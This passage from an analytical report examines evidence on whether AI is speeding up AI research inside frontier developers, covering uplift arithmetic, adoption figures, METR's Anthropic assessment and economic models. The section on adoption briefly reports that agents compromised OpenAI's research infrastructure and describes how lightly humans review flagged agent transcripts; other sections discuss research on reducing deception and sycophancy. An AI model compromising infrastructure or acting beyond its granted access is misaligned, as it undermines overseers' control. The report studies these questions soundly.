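Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, yet it was one of the two models developers in the first trial were using when AI slowed them down. The two results are compatible because METR's professionals come to each task as a new employee would, without knowing the code. Someone with five years on a project may do the same work much faster. The tasks are also self-contained, and a program can usually score them. Open-source maintainers who reviewed AI-written changes for METR would have rejected about half of those that had passed such automatic tests, according to METR's *Notes*.

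A simple calculation relates success on tasks to uplift. Suppose an engineer gives an agent a task that takes eight hours by hand. Writing the instructions takes half an hour, checking the result takes an hour, and the engineer does the whole task by hand if the agent fails.

| Agent's success rate | Uplift if checking takes 1 hour | Uplift if checking takes 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.9 |
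| 80% | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 99% | 5.1 | 1.7 |

An agent that succeeds half the time helps a little when its work is easy to check, but otherwise slows people down. Even near-perfect agents add little if people still check everything slowly. Real engineers would do better than this by learning which tasks to hand over. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks close to its time horizon and always failed on another third, so a 50% success rate need not mean a 50% chance of success on each task.

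Records from real work suggest much shorter horizons than the tests do. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents inside OpenAI finish 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the systems that run its models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares a benchmark 80% horizon of 26.7 hours with figures from inside OpenAI and Google and finds it 133 and 177 times as long, which would put the internal horizons at 12 and 9 minutes. Naam's benchmark figure is an extrapolation from a general capability index, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Even so, gaps this large make it unsafe to assume that an AI with a one-week horizon on tests can do a week of research work.

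### Tests of research skill and judgement

Few public tests focus on AI research, so OpenAI built its own. According to The Decoder, the company's self-improvement index combines tasks from real research, in which models debug research systems, speed up low-level code, adjust training recipes, run experiments and try to improve another model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5. Luna, the cheapest model in the same family, also beat GPT-5.5, so the ability to do these tasks is getting cheaper as well as improving. Yet according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached the "High" level for self-improvement in the company's safety framework.

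A gain of 16.2 points can't be converted into research uplift. The suite is internal, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI gives credit for finding a bug or only for fixing it, how heavily it weights debugging in the total, or how a human researcher would score. A model could gain 16 points by writing much faster code while getting no better at choosing experiments. The index is best suited to comparing OpenAI's models with one another, as long as the company keeps the tasks and scoring the same.

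Judgement is harder to test because there is often no agreed right answer. METR's November update includes two attempts, in which models designed new tests of AI and scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, got a similar result after trying six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's everyday work. None met the standard that Epoch sets for an employee.

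The closest test for research ideas is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026). Experienced AI safety researchers compared proposals for experiments, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The test uses only the 92 pairs about which the researchers felt strongly. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal that the researchers preferred. The best model, Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for an experienced researcher.

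With 92 pairs, the margin of error on a score of 60% is about ten points either way. Fable 5 was clearly worse than the researchers but only just distinguishable from guessing, which would give 50%. This suggests that skill at coding doesn't automatically bring research judgement. TASTE measures agreement with researchers' preferences, though, so a model with better judgement than theirs could also score badly. Nobody ran all the proposed experiments to find out which were worth doing.

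This evidence bears on premise 1, that AI can take over much of AI research before most other work. The tests so far suggest that AI can take over much of the engineering while people still choose the questions. The work left to people would then limit the uplift, as in Amdahl's law, however long AI's time horizon becomes.

### Agents that do research on their own

Agents already do better than people on research questions that have a clear score. In an earlier experiment, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents work on how to train a strong model when only a weaker model is available to supervise it. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and built on the results. Their score was the share of the performance gap recovered, where 1 means the strong model does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Anthropic reports that the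 agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, well above a baseline that human researchers had tuned. The run cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour including model training, less than half the hourly rate METR paid developers in its second trial.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents devised training methods and data, tested them against several safety benchmarks at once, and had to leave the model's general abilities largely intact. They found a fix for all ten. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for human researchers.

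Chen and colleagues tested whether the agents had merely learned to satisfy the benchmarks. The best methods also worked on benchmarks that the agents had not seen, in simulated conversations with a hostile user, and on models up to 4.7 times larger, which makes the fixes much more convincing. The comparison with people is weaker, because the agents' 85% comes from a method that they had refined through repeated testing, while the human figure is an average over ideas that researchers proposed. Part of the difference therefore reflects the many rounds of testing, which people could also have used, though they would have needed far more staff time.

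Chen and colleagues chose these failures because public benchmarks for them already existed. People had decided that deception mattered and worked out how to score it. Nobody has done this for most research questions, and the judgement tests suggest that current models would do it badly. The experiments show a large gain in labour on well-defined problems, but they don't measure how much of a developer's research consists of such problems.

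None of these trials and tests measures the output of a whole laboratory. Nine agents on one problem can have all the chips they need. If every employee started a run like that, the runs would have to share limited experiment compute, and staff would have to work out which of thousands of results belonged in the next model. The gain for the laboratory could be far smaller than the gain on each problem, or larger if agents made it worthwhile to pursue questions that staff had never had time for.

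The experiment closest to the feedback loop comes from the start-up Weco AI. Its research agent, AIDE, treats machine-learning engineering as a search through a branching tree of programs, testing each one and building on the most promising. AI Engineer describes the newer system, AIDE², as an outer loop that rewrites this agent's code, tests each version within a fixed budget and keeps those that do better. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) reports that after eight days the system beat an agent that human experts had tuned by hand for two years.

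Two years is about 90 times as long as eight days, but that ratio doesn't measure research uplift. The two years are calendar time, not hours of work, and AIDE² could build on an approach that people had already invented. It also rewrote only the software around a model, not the model itself, so the gains may run out once that software is close to the best the model can use. Researchers could test this by putting the improved agent in charge of the outer loop and repeating the run on the same budget. If each new agent found improvements at least as large as its predecessor had, the loop would be compounding, at least for a while. If the gains shrank from run to run, that would suggest the eight-day run had mostly found the easy improvements.

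## How fast developers adopt their own AI

A research agent speeds up a developer only if the staff use it in their ordinary work. Anthropic and OpenAI have published enough about their own use of AI to test roughly whether this happens. Their staff hand over coding and experiments to new models within months, but people still make nearly all the decisions about what to research.

### Why adoption can be fast

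An AI developer can use its own new model without waiting for its release, comparing suppliers or negotiating a contract, as a hospital or bank would have to. Anthropic's staff were working with its Mythos Preview model before the company published a report on the model's abilities and risks in April 2026. According to Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, the code each contributor produced rose from 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter, when staff had Mythos Preview. The timing fits quick adoption, although staff may also have been getting better at using older models.

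Developers also give their staff a great deal of computing power. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the median user in its research organisation was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and one in ten was using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, these rates come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million a year, which few other employers would spend on software for one person. OpenAI's real cost is presumably lower.

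The staff are also unusually skilled users, but skill spreads more slowly than access. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, infers from the tenfold gap in spending that a few people are comfortable running many agents while most use them sparingly. If the heaviest users get value in proportion to their spending, AI could speed up research at OpenAI considerably more as others copy them, even without a better model. But if much of that spending is wasted, the median user may already be getting most of the benefit.

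OpenAI adds that agent use has grown faster among its researchers than on its other teams. Those teams presumably have similar access, so the difference probably comes from the work or the people who do it. This modestly supports the premise that AI can take over AI research before most other work.

### What slows adoption down

People have to check what AI produces. An engineer who used to spend an hour a day reviewing code would need a full eight-hour day to review eight times as much code with the same care. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes human code review as a new bottleneck. The company now has Claude review every proposed change first. A retrospective test found that Claude's review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's chatbot site, which would help but is a weak reason for people to stop reading the code.

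Agents also often need human help with long tasks. Over six months at OpenAI, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. But Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding work rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026, as judged by another Claude model. *My picture of the present in AI* describes AI-written code as generally sloppier and less well understood than code by human engineers, but says this matters less in much of AI research, where experiments tend to be small and self-contained.

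Security rules can keep the newest models out of research. In July 2026, after agents compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training and restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities.

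In the following week, Astra-class models received 59% less computing power in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed. About 85% of the freed capacity went to other models, so the total computing power used fell by only about 2%. Rules like these could slow the feedback loop while keeping the company's computers almost as busy.

Such delays may become more common. Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress. Automatic monitoring takes much less staff time. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic's system blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion agent decisions it analysed that August. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people review only about 50.

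Developers have been slowest to hand over the choice of what to research. At OpenAI, people still set priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. High-level planning accounts for very little of what agents write there. Anthropic tested models on smaller decisions, using 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone off course. The models suggested a next step without seeing what followed. A separate Claude model, which was shown how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time.

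At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both rates held generally, Claude would choose better than people overall only if people chose badly more than two-thirds of the time. That seems unlikely at a leading developer, so staff have good reason to keep making these decisions themselves for now.

### What the companies' figures count

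No figure that developers publish measures how much research they get done. "Merged" code is code that staff have accepted into the company's shared codebase.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026: over 80% of merged code | Lines of production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude |
| Anthropic, April–June 2026: 8 times as much merged code | Lines per contributor per day, compared with 2021–2024 |
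| Anthropic, August 2026: AI leads 26% of research and development work | Work that Claude mostly does by itself while people supervise at a high level |
| OpenAI, August 2026: 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Hours that agents run, in units of eight hours |
| OpenAI, September 2026: an "automated research intern" | Ability to do well-defined research tasks under human direction |
| Google, 2026: AI in almost all coding and technical design | Any use of AI in the work, however slight |

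AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's code before the company launched its coding agent in February 2025. The 80% figure probably understates how much code AI now writes. It excludes scripts and experimental code, and Anthropic's leaders put the share at 90% or more when they include them. Anthropic also can't trace all of Claude's work. Output per contributor is 8 times its old level, so the untraced fifth could amount to 1.6 times everything a contributor used to merge. Engineers now write very little by hand, so much of that fifth must come from Claude or other programs. But a high share doesn't by itself mean faster research, because instructing the AI and checking its work also take time.

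The 26% figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. It rates AI's role in tasks on a scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full autonomy). IT之家 attributes the scale to Epoch AI, which had used such ratings for a list of over sixty AI research tasks. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work but fully autonomous in none of it.

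IT之家 gives the AI-led share as under 1% in February, while Chan and colleagues give 1% in March. The rise is steep either way, but part of it may come from the rating scale. A modest improvement in a model can move a whole category of work from "collaborates" to "leads", and all of that category then counts as AI-led when none of it did before. By the formula for partial automation, making 26% of the work instant and leaving the rest unchanged would make research at most 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be larger because AI also helps with most of the remaining work, but the ratings do not measure how much time that saves.

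OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for each day that people work measures how long its agents run, although Kahn describes it as more than three days of "research output". An eight-hour run counts as a full workday even if the agent fails, and an agent that finishes a day's work in ten minutes adds only about a fiftieth of a workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* correctly interprets the figure as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. The figure is still good evidence of adoption, because before June the agents' total running time was below the staff's working time. Experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown as well.

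OpenAI's research intern milestone reflects what AI can do more than how much developers use it. OpenAI set the goal itself in autumn 2025 and announced on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had met it. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with the week-long time horizons of recent models. OpenAI's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, is much more demanding. According to Kahn, such a system could set its own research questions with less human input.

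Google's disclosure, which Chan and colleagues quote, is the broadest and the least precise. The company uses AI in "almost all work that involves writing code or configuration", and to differing degrees in technical design and the search for research ideas. Even use this wide can have no visible effect on progress. Google DeepMind reported in October that its progress had not significantly sped up.

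### From eight times the code to research uplift

In July 2026 Kwa tried to work out how much research uplift an eightfold increase in merged code implies. Let C be the amount of code, N the amount of other research work, and β the share of time that researchers spent on code before AI. In his simplest model, research output Y is

Y = C^β N^(1−β).

If code grows M-fold and other work stays the same, the research uplift is

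U = M^β.

Kwa sets β at 0.5, so with M = 8 the uplift is √8, or about 2.8.

In this model, researchers keep spending half their time on code. In practice they might spend less, because they have enough of it, or more, because it has become so cheap. Kwa therefore also uses a model that allows different values of σ, here the elasticity of substitution between code and other research work. If AI makes each hour of coding g times as productive, and researchers divide their time in the best way for research, then

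U = [βg^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ−1).

The table shows what an eightfold increase in code implies at different values of σ.

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding (g) | Share of time now spent on code | Research uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

When code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers shift their time to that other work. They can then produce eight times as much code only if coding has become extremely fast, which frees a lot of time for the rest of the job. When code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time on it and need a smaller speed-up. The two effects nearly cancel, partly by luck, because the result depends least on σ when M is about 7.4, which is close to eight.

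The result depends much more on β, the share of their time that researchers used to spend on code. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable, and he says he is very unsure of it. With the same eightfold increase, the uplift is 1.9 if β is 0.3 and 4.3 if β is 0.7. The uplift is less than 2 for any β below one-third.

The eightfold figure is also a doubtful measure of useful code, and Anthropic itself says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. AI may write more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing by the central estimate, 1.83, would reduce the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. The uplift would then fall from 2.3–2.7 to 1.8–2.1 in a version of the model where AI speeds up unimportant code more than important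 code. Kwa replies that AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times its old level, so longer code can't explain most of the later rise. This is a good point about the later rise, but the eightfold total still includes any padding from before it.

Some of the new code may do little for research. Kwa's examples from METR include a program that maps a project's tasks and a full statistical reanalysis done for a single check. Merged code also includes work on Anthropic's products, such as the more than 800 fixes Claude shipped in April 2026, which cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service for outside programmers a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. It was probably valuable to customers, but it did not speed up the development of the next model by four years.

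The model also assumes that staff divide their time in the way that produces the most research. That is a strong assumption, since developers in METR's first trial couldn't tell whether AI was speeding them up. Staff may also write code because it has become fun, even when other work would produce more research.

Kwa thinks an uplift below 2 is unlikely and puts his central estimate at 2.5. He points out that the calculation counts only AI's help with code. If AI also made other work 1.3 times as productive, the simple model's answer would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. But two moderate corrections would instead lower it to 1.6. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of it adds almost nothing, useful code has grown only 2.7-fold. Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with him. The calculation makes a research uplift above 2 plausible but does not establish it.

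### What staff report

Staff surveys avoid the problem of counting code, but people often mean different things by productivity. In an early Anthropic survey, employees reported using Claude in 60% of their work and believed it made them 50% more productive. Most said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. Employees also said 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise.

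That last figure makes a simple comparison of times misleading. Suppose an engineer works 40 hours with AI, spending 30 on essential tasks that would have taken 45 without it and 10 on a dashboard that would have taken 115. All of this would have taken 160 hours without AI, so she seems four times as productive. But without AI she would have skipped the dashboard and finished the essential tasks in 45 hours.

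Anthropic tried to exclude such extra work when it polled 130 research staff in March 2026, by asking how much they produced with Mythos Preview, compared with no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic considers a large gain plausible but expects that the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

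*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that the true figure was much lower. It defines uplift as how much faster staff would have to work without AI, in meetings and thinking as well as coding, to do as well as they do with it. Redwood's April estimate, made with low confidence, was about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. This estimate is also a judgement, but the definition is better suited to forecasting because it excludes time saved on tasks that nobody needed. Uplift in this sense also differs from the effect of hiring more people, who would partly duplicate each other's work.

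In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research, and used this to argue that its models posed little risk. It based the conclusion mainly on another staff survey, which 16 employees answered. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identified several problems with the survey.

The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so all 16 employees could have thought the chance was 40% and still chosen it. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

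The framing also favoured low answers. Anthropic told staff at the start of the survey that it would use the results to help rule a higher risk level in or out, and a table containing the main question referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see". Five people at first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. METR's account mentions no such follow-up with those who gave the lowest answer. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but following up on only the worrying answers can only make the result more reassuring.

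Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR criticised the company for counting this as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of its own tests and months of public use without signs of automated research. It also objected that AI could greatly speed up research without being able to replace a researcher completely. If AI did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction, participants might still have answered no.

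The March poll and the February survey are probably biased in opposite directions. People tend to overestimate how much time AI saves them, but a survey designed to rule out a dangerous ability encourages them to understate it. Forecasters therefore can't apply the same discount to everything that developers' staff report.

### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can test released models and read what companies choose to publish. They can't inspect the work records behind Anthropic's 26% figure or find out how much of OpenAI's agent time produced anything useful. Toner and colleagues say outside knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures. Chan and colleagues add that current reporting laws do not adequately cover internal research use or do not specify what companies must measure. Developers use their most capable models internally first, so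 a large change in research could begin before outsiders see the model responsible.

Giving independent evaluators access only partly solves this. METR examined extensive private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR and Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to interpret much of the data.

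In August, Anthropic reported that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers have no good way to settle such disagreements.

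Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, give them access comparable to that of its own risk staff, and have them monitor figures such as the AI-led share of research. This would make the figures more trustworthy, but they still wouldn't measure research output. Chan and colleagues also want companies to report how they divide research spending among staff, experiment compute and the compute that runs AI researchers. Outsiders could use those numbers to help estimate the returns to research as AI takes over more of the work, which they can't do from counts of code or agent hours.

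## Whether AI progress has sped up inside developers

AI could write nearly all of a developer's code without the developer's models improving any faster. To tell whether the pace has changed, we need a record of how good successive models were, including those the company never released. METR examined such a record at Anthropic in autumn 2026 and concluded that the models were improving about twice as fast as before. It guessed that AI had caused most of the speed-up. A few weeks earlier, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up in its own progress.

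### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. METR also learned when each model became available to most Anthropic employees. These dates put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones, which matters because a model can help build its successor even if it is never released.

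The main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that it has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 until then. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum thread with a redrawn version of METR's chart, uses 29 points a year for the recent trend, which puts the earlier one at about 15. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

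| Estimate | Pace as a multiple of the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because, according to Brinsa, it covers only errors in each model's score and leaves out the choice of models. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes mainly from different assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are. Test results show which of two tasks is harder, but the estimate of how much harder depends partly on the statistical model. If the estimated gaps in difficulty between the hardest tasks are larger, the newest AI models have improved more and recent progress looks faster. METR found that most of the alternative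 assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the benchmarks alone can't rule out a very small speed-up.

METR also relied on evidence that it could not publish. METR says it kept the right to disclose when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. Bot Mutiny lists some of what is missing: intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. This evidence persuaded most of the team that the pace had roughly doubled. Their figure is close to the benchmark estimate and draws on evidence the public has not seen, which counts in the estimate's favour, but nobody outside can check their reasoning.

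Two problems with the process give little reason to doubt the estimate of the pace. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but that check concerned another question. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, but METR disclosed the offer and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR's dependence on Anthropic's goodwill is a more lasting problem, and METR notes that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions.

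### Other explanations for the speed-up

AI assistance may not explain how the speed-up began. METR accepts that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Reasoning models are a more specific possible cause of faster progress. Developers train them, mostly by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether their arrival in 2024 changed the pace of progress. The study used four measures of capability and eight possible curves, ranging from a straight line to a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions against later models, then added a data point and repeated the test.

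On three of the measures (the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Other accelerating curves also predicted individual measures well, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate. Still, a lasting speed-up of this size happened when coding agents were too weak to have caused it.

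nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, applies the same idea to Anthropic. The 2024 break in the industry's trend came from OpenAI's models, whose pace roughly doubled and then held steady. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Neither company has sped up twice. Anthropic may simply have got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI.

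Reasoning training explains the public data at least as well as AI assistance does, because it accounts for both the date and the size of the change. It also predicts METR's later finding that the new pace has lasted. It doesn't account for METR's confidence that AI had become the main cause by October 2026, which rests on redacted evidence. Both explanations could be right if reasoning training started the speed-up and AI assistance has since kept it going as the easy gains from that training ran out.

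A larger model could also have caused a one-time jump that looks like faster growth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models alone fit a single jump at Mythos, with about the same pace before and after. Including unreleased models weakens this explanation. It raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and METR found that it made a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump.

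But dprkay shows that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old pace also fits the data well. If the old pace was 15 points a year, growth at 1.63 times that pace adds about 24 of the 29 points, and the jump accounts for the other five or so. Next year's gain would then be about 24 points unless there were another jump. METR confidently rules out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, and Kaplan's figures on the modest compute behind most of the 2026 Claude models are consistent with this, but neither rules out a single unusually large model.

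Tuning models to benchmarks could also make scores rise faster than real ability. Including every developer's models lowers the estimate to 1.4, and Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR, which does not choose between them. AECI may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, in which case 1.4 is closer to the truth. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case their scores distort the comparison and the higher estimate could still be right.

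Epoch AI found no acceleration on its fourth measure, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting on which developers have not focused their reinforcement learning. The result is a reason for caution, although Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. AECI is also running out of hard tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues report the same problem with tests of AI research skills. METR therefore limits its claim to well-specified tasks. A speed-up confined to such tasks could still strengthen the feedback loop, because much AI research consists of them, but it would be weaker evidence about the rest of the economy.

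It is still possible that Anthropic was slow before. If 20 points a year better reflects its earlier pace than 15, then 29 points is only 1.45 times as fast. nostalgebraist points out that Anthropic's old trend was slightly steeper than OpenAI's had been before reasoning models, so Anthropic was slow mainly compared with OpenAI's pace since 2024. Catching up with OpenAI's methods would be real progress but a poor basis for predicting more acceleration.

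The most reasonable reading of the public evidence seems to be a speed-up by a factor of 1.4 to 2 on well-specified tasks. The cause of this speed-up is much less certain than the speed-up itself.

### Why Google DeepMind found no speed-up

Google published *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its safety report for the model of that name, in October. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Decrypt's article on Google DeepMind's findings that month, reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind credited to more compute and more investment by the organisation.

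In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, appeared to contradict this. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, in The News International, reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains. He used the term to mean AI helping to build its successors.

Both statements could be true. As ideas get harder to find, keeping progress steady takes more research effort. If AI supplied that extra effort, it would be a major factor in every recent gain even though the index rose no faster than before. More frequent releases don't show that progress has sped up either. Epoch AI had to correct for them in its study, because a company that divides the same progress among more models can look faster than it is. The setting may also have affected the statements, since a company has reason to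 be cautious about such claims in a safety report and generous with them in an interview about its products.

The difference between Google and Anthropic is harder to explain by how much each company uses AI. At Google, about 12% of code changes needed no human contribution. At Anthropic, AI led 26% of research and development work over the summer, under human supervision. These figures measure different things, but they aren't evidence that one company had automated its research while the other had barely begun.

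Differences in measurement probably explain some of the gap. Each company uses its own index, and METR's estimates from Anthropic's data alone ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the analysis. A laboratory with equally noisy data could have sped up by a third and still truthfully report no significant change. The choice of baseline also matters. If Google's models had already gained from reasoning training when its comparison period began, that speed-up would be part of Google's steady trend but would appear as a break in Anthropic's.

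Some of the difference between Anthropic and Google may be real. Anthropic could have found better ways to use agents, or coding could have been closer to limiting its staff's work. A fair comparison would put both companies' models on one index, including the unreleased ones, and date each model by when staff could first use it. Until then, Google's result is a good reason not to extend METR's estimate to the whole industry, but weak evidence that the estimate is wrong for Anthropic.

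### From doubled progress to tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have increased research labour by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result to estimate the increase in labour. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only its redacted version.

Her starting point is that progress comes from training compute as well as software. Let c be the number of times training compute doubles in a year and s the number of times software efficiency does. Effective compute then doubles c + s times a year. If this total has to double while c stays the same, software has to speed up by a factor of

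(2(c + s) − c) / s = 2 + c/s.

The factor is 3 if compute and software used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if software contributed twice as much as compute. Cotra gets about 2.5 to 3, and widens the range to 2 to 3 because METR's estimate and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Next she asks how much labour that speed-up would take. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and compute stays on its old path, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour, so making it 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

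The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Hiring used to offset this, but faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. If software efficiency used to double 1.33 times a year, as in Tadepalli's October calibration, six months at 2.5 times that pace puts it about one doubling ahead of where it would have been. If returns to research labour are about 1, keeping up the new pace then takes roughly twice as much labour as reaching it did, or 8 to 18 times the old amount. Cotra settles on about 10 and calls the figure very uncertain.

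She cites reports from Anthropic's staff in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. These numbers came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. Kwa (2026) used a more careful method, based on code output in the second quarter, and estimated a speedup of 2.5 times, counting only help with code. Reaching a tenfold speedup by October would have taken a fourfold rise in about five months. That is possible given how quickly the models improved, but an informal poll is weak evidence for such a large rise.

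### If experiment compute grew as well

Cotra's answer depends on experiment compute staying on its previous trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that a company with more productive researchers would want to give them more chips. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experiment compute.

Tadepalli borrows a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which L is research labour and C is experiment compute:

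software progress = constant × L^0.55 × C^0.45.

Suppose AI makes each researcher K times as productive. People then have K times as many ideas ready to test, so an extra chip is worth more than it was. In this formula, the value of an extra chip depends only on the ratio of labour to compute, and it returns to its old level once compute has also grown K-fold. If the price of chips does not depend on how many the company uses, the best response is therefore to multiply experiment compute by K. Software progress speeds up by

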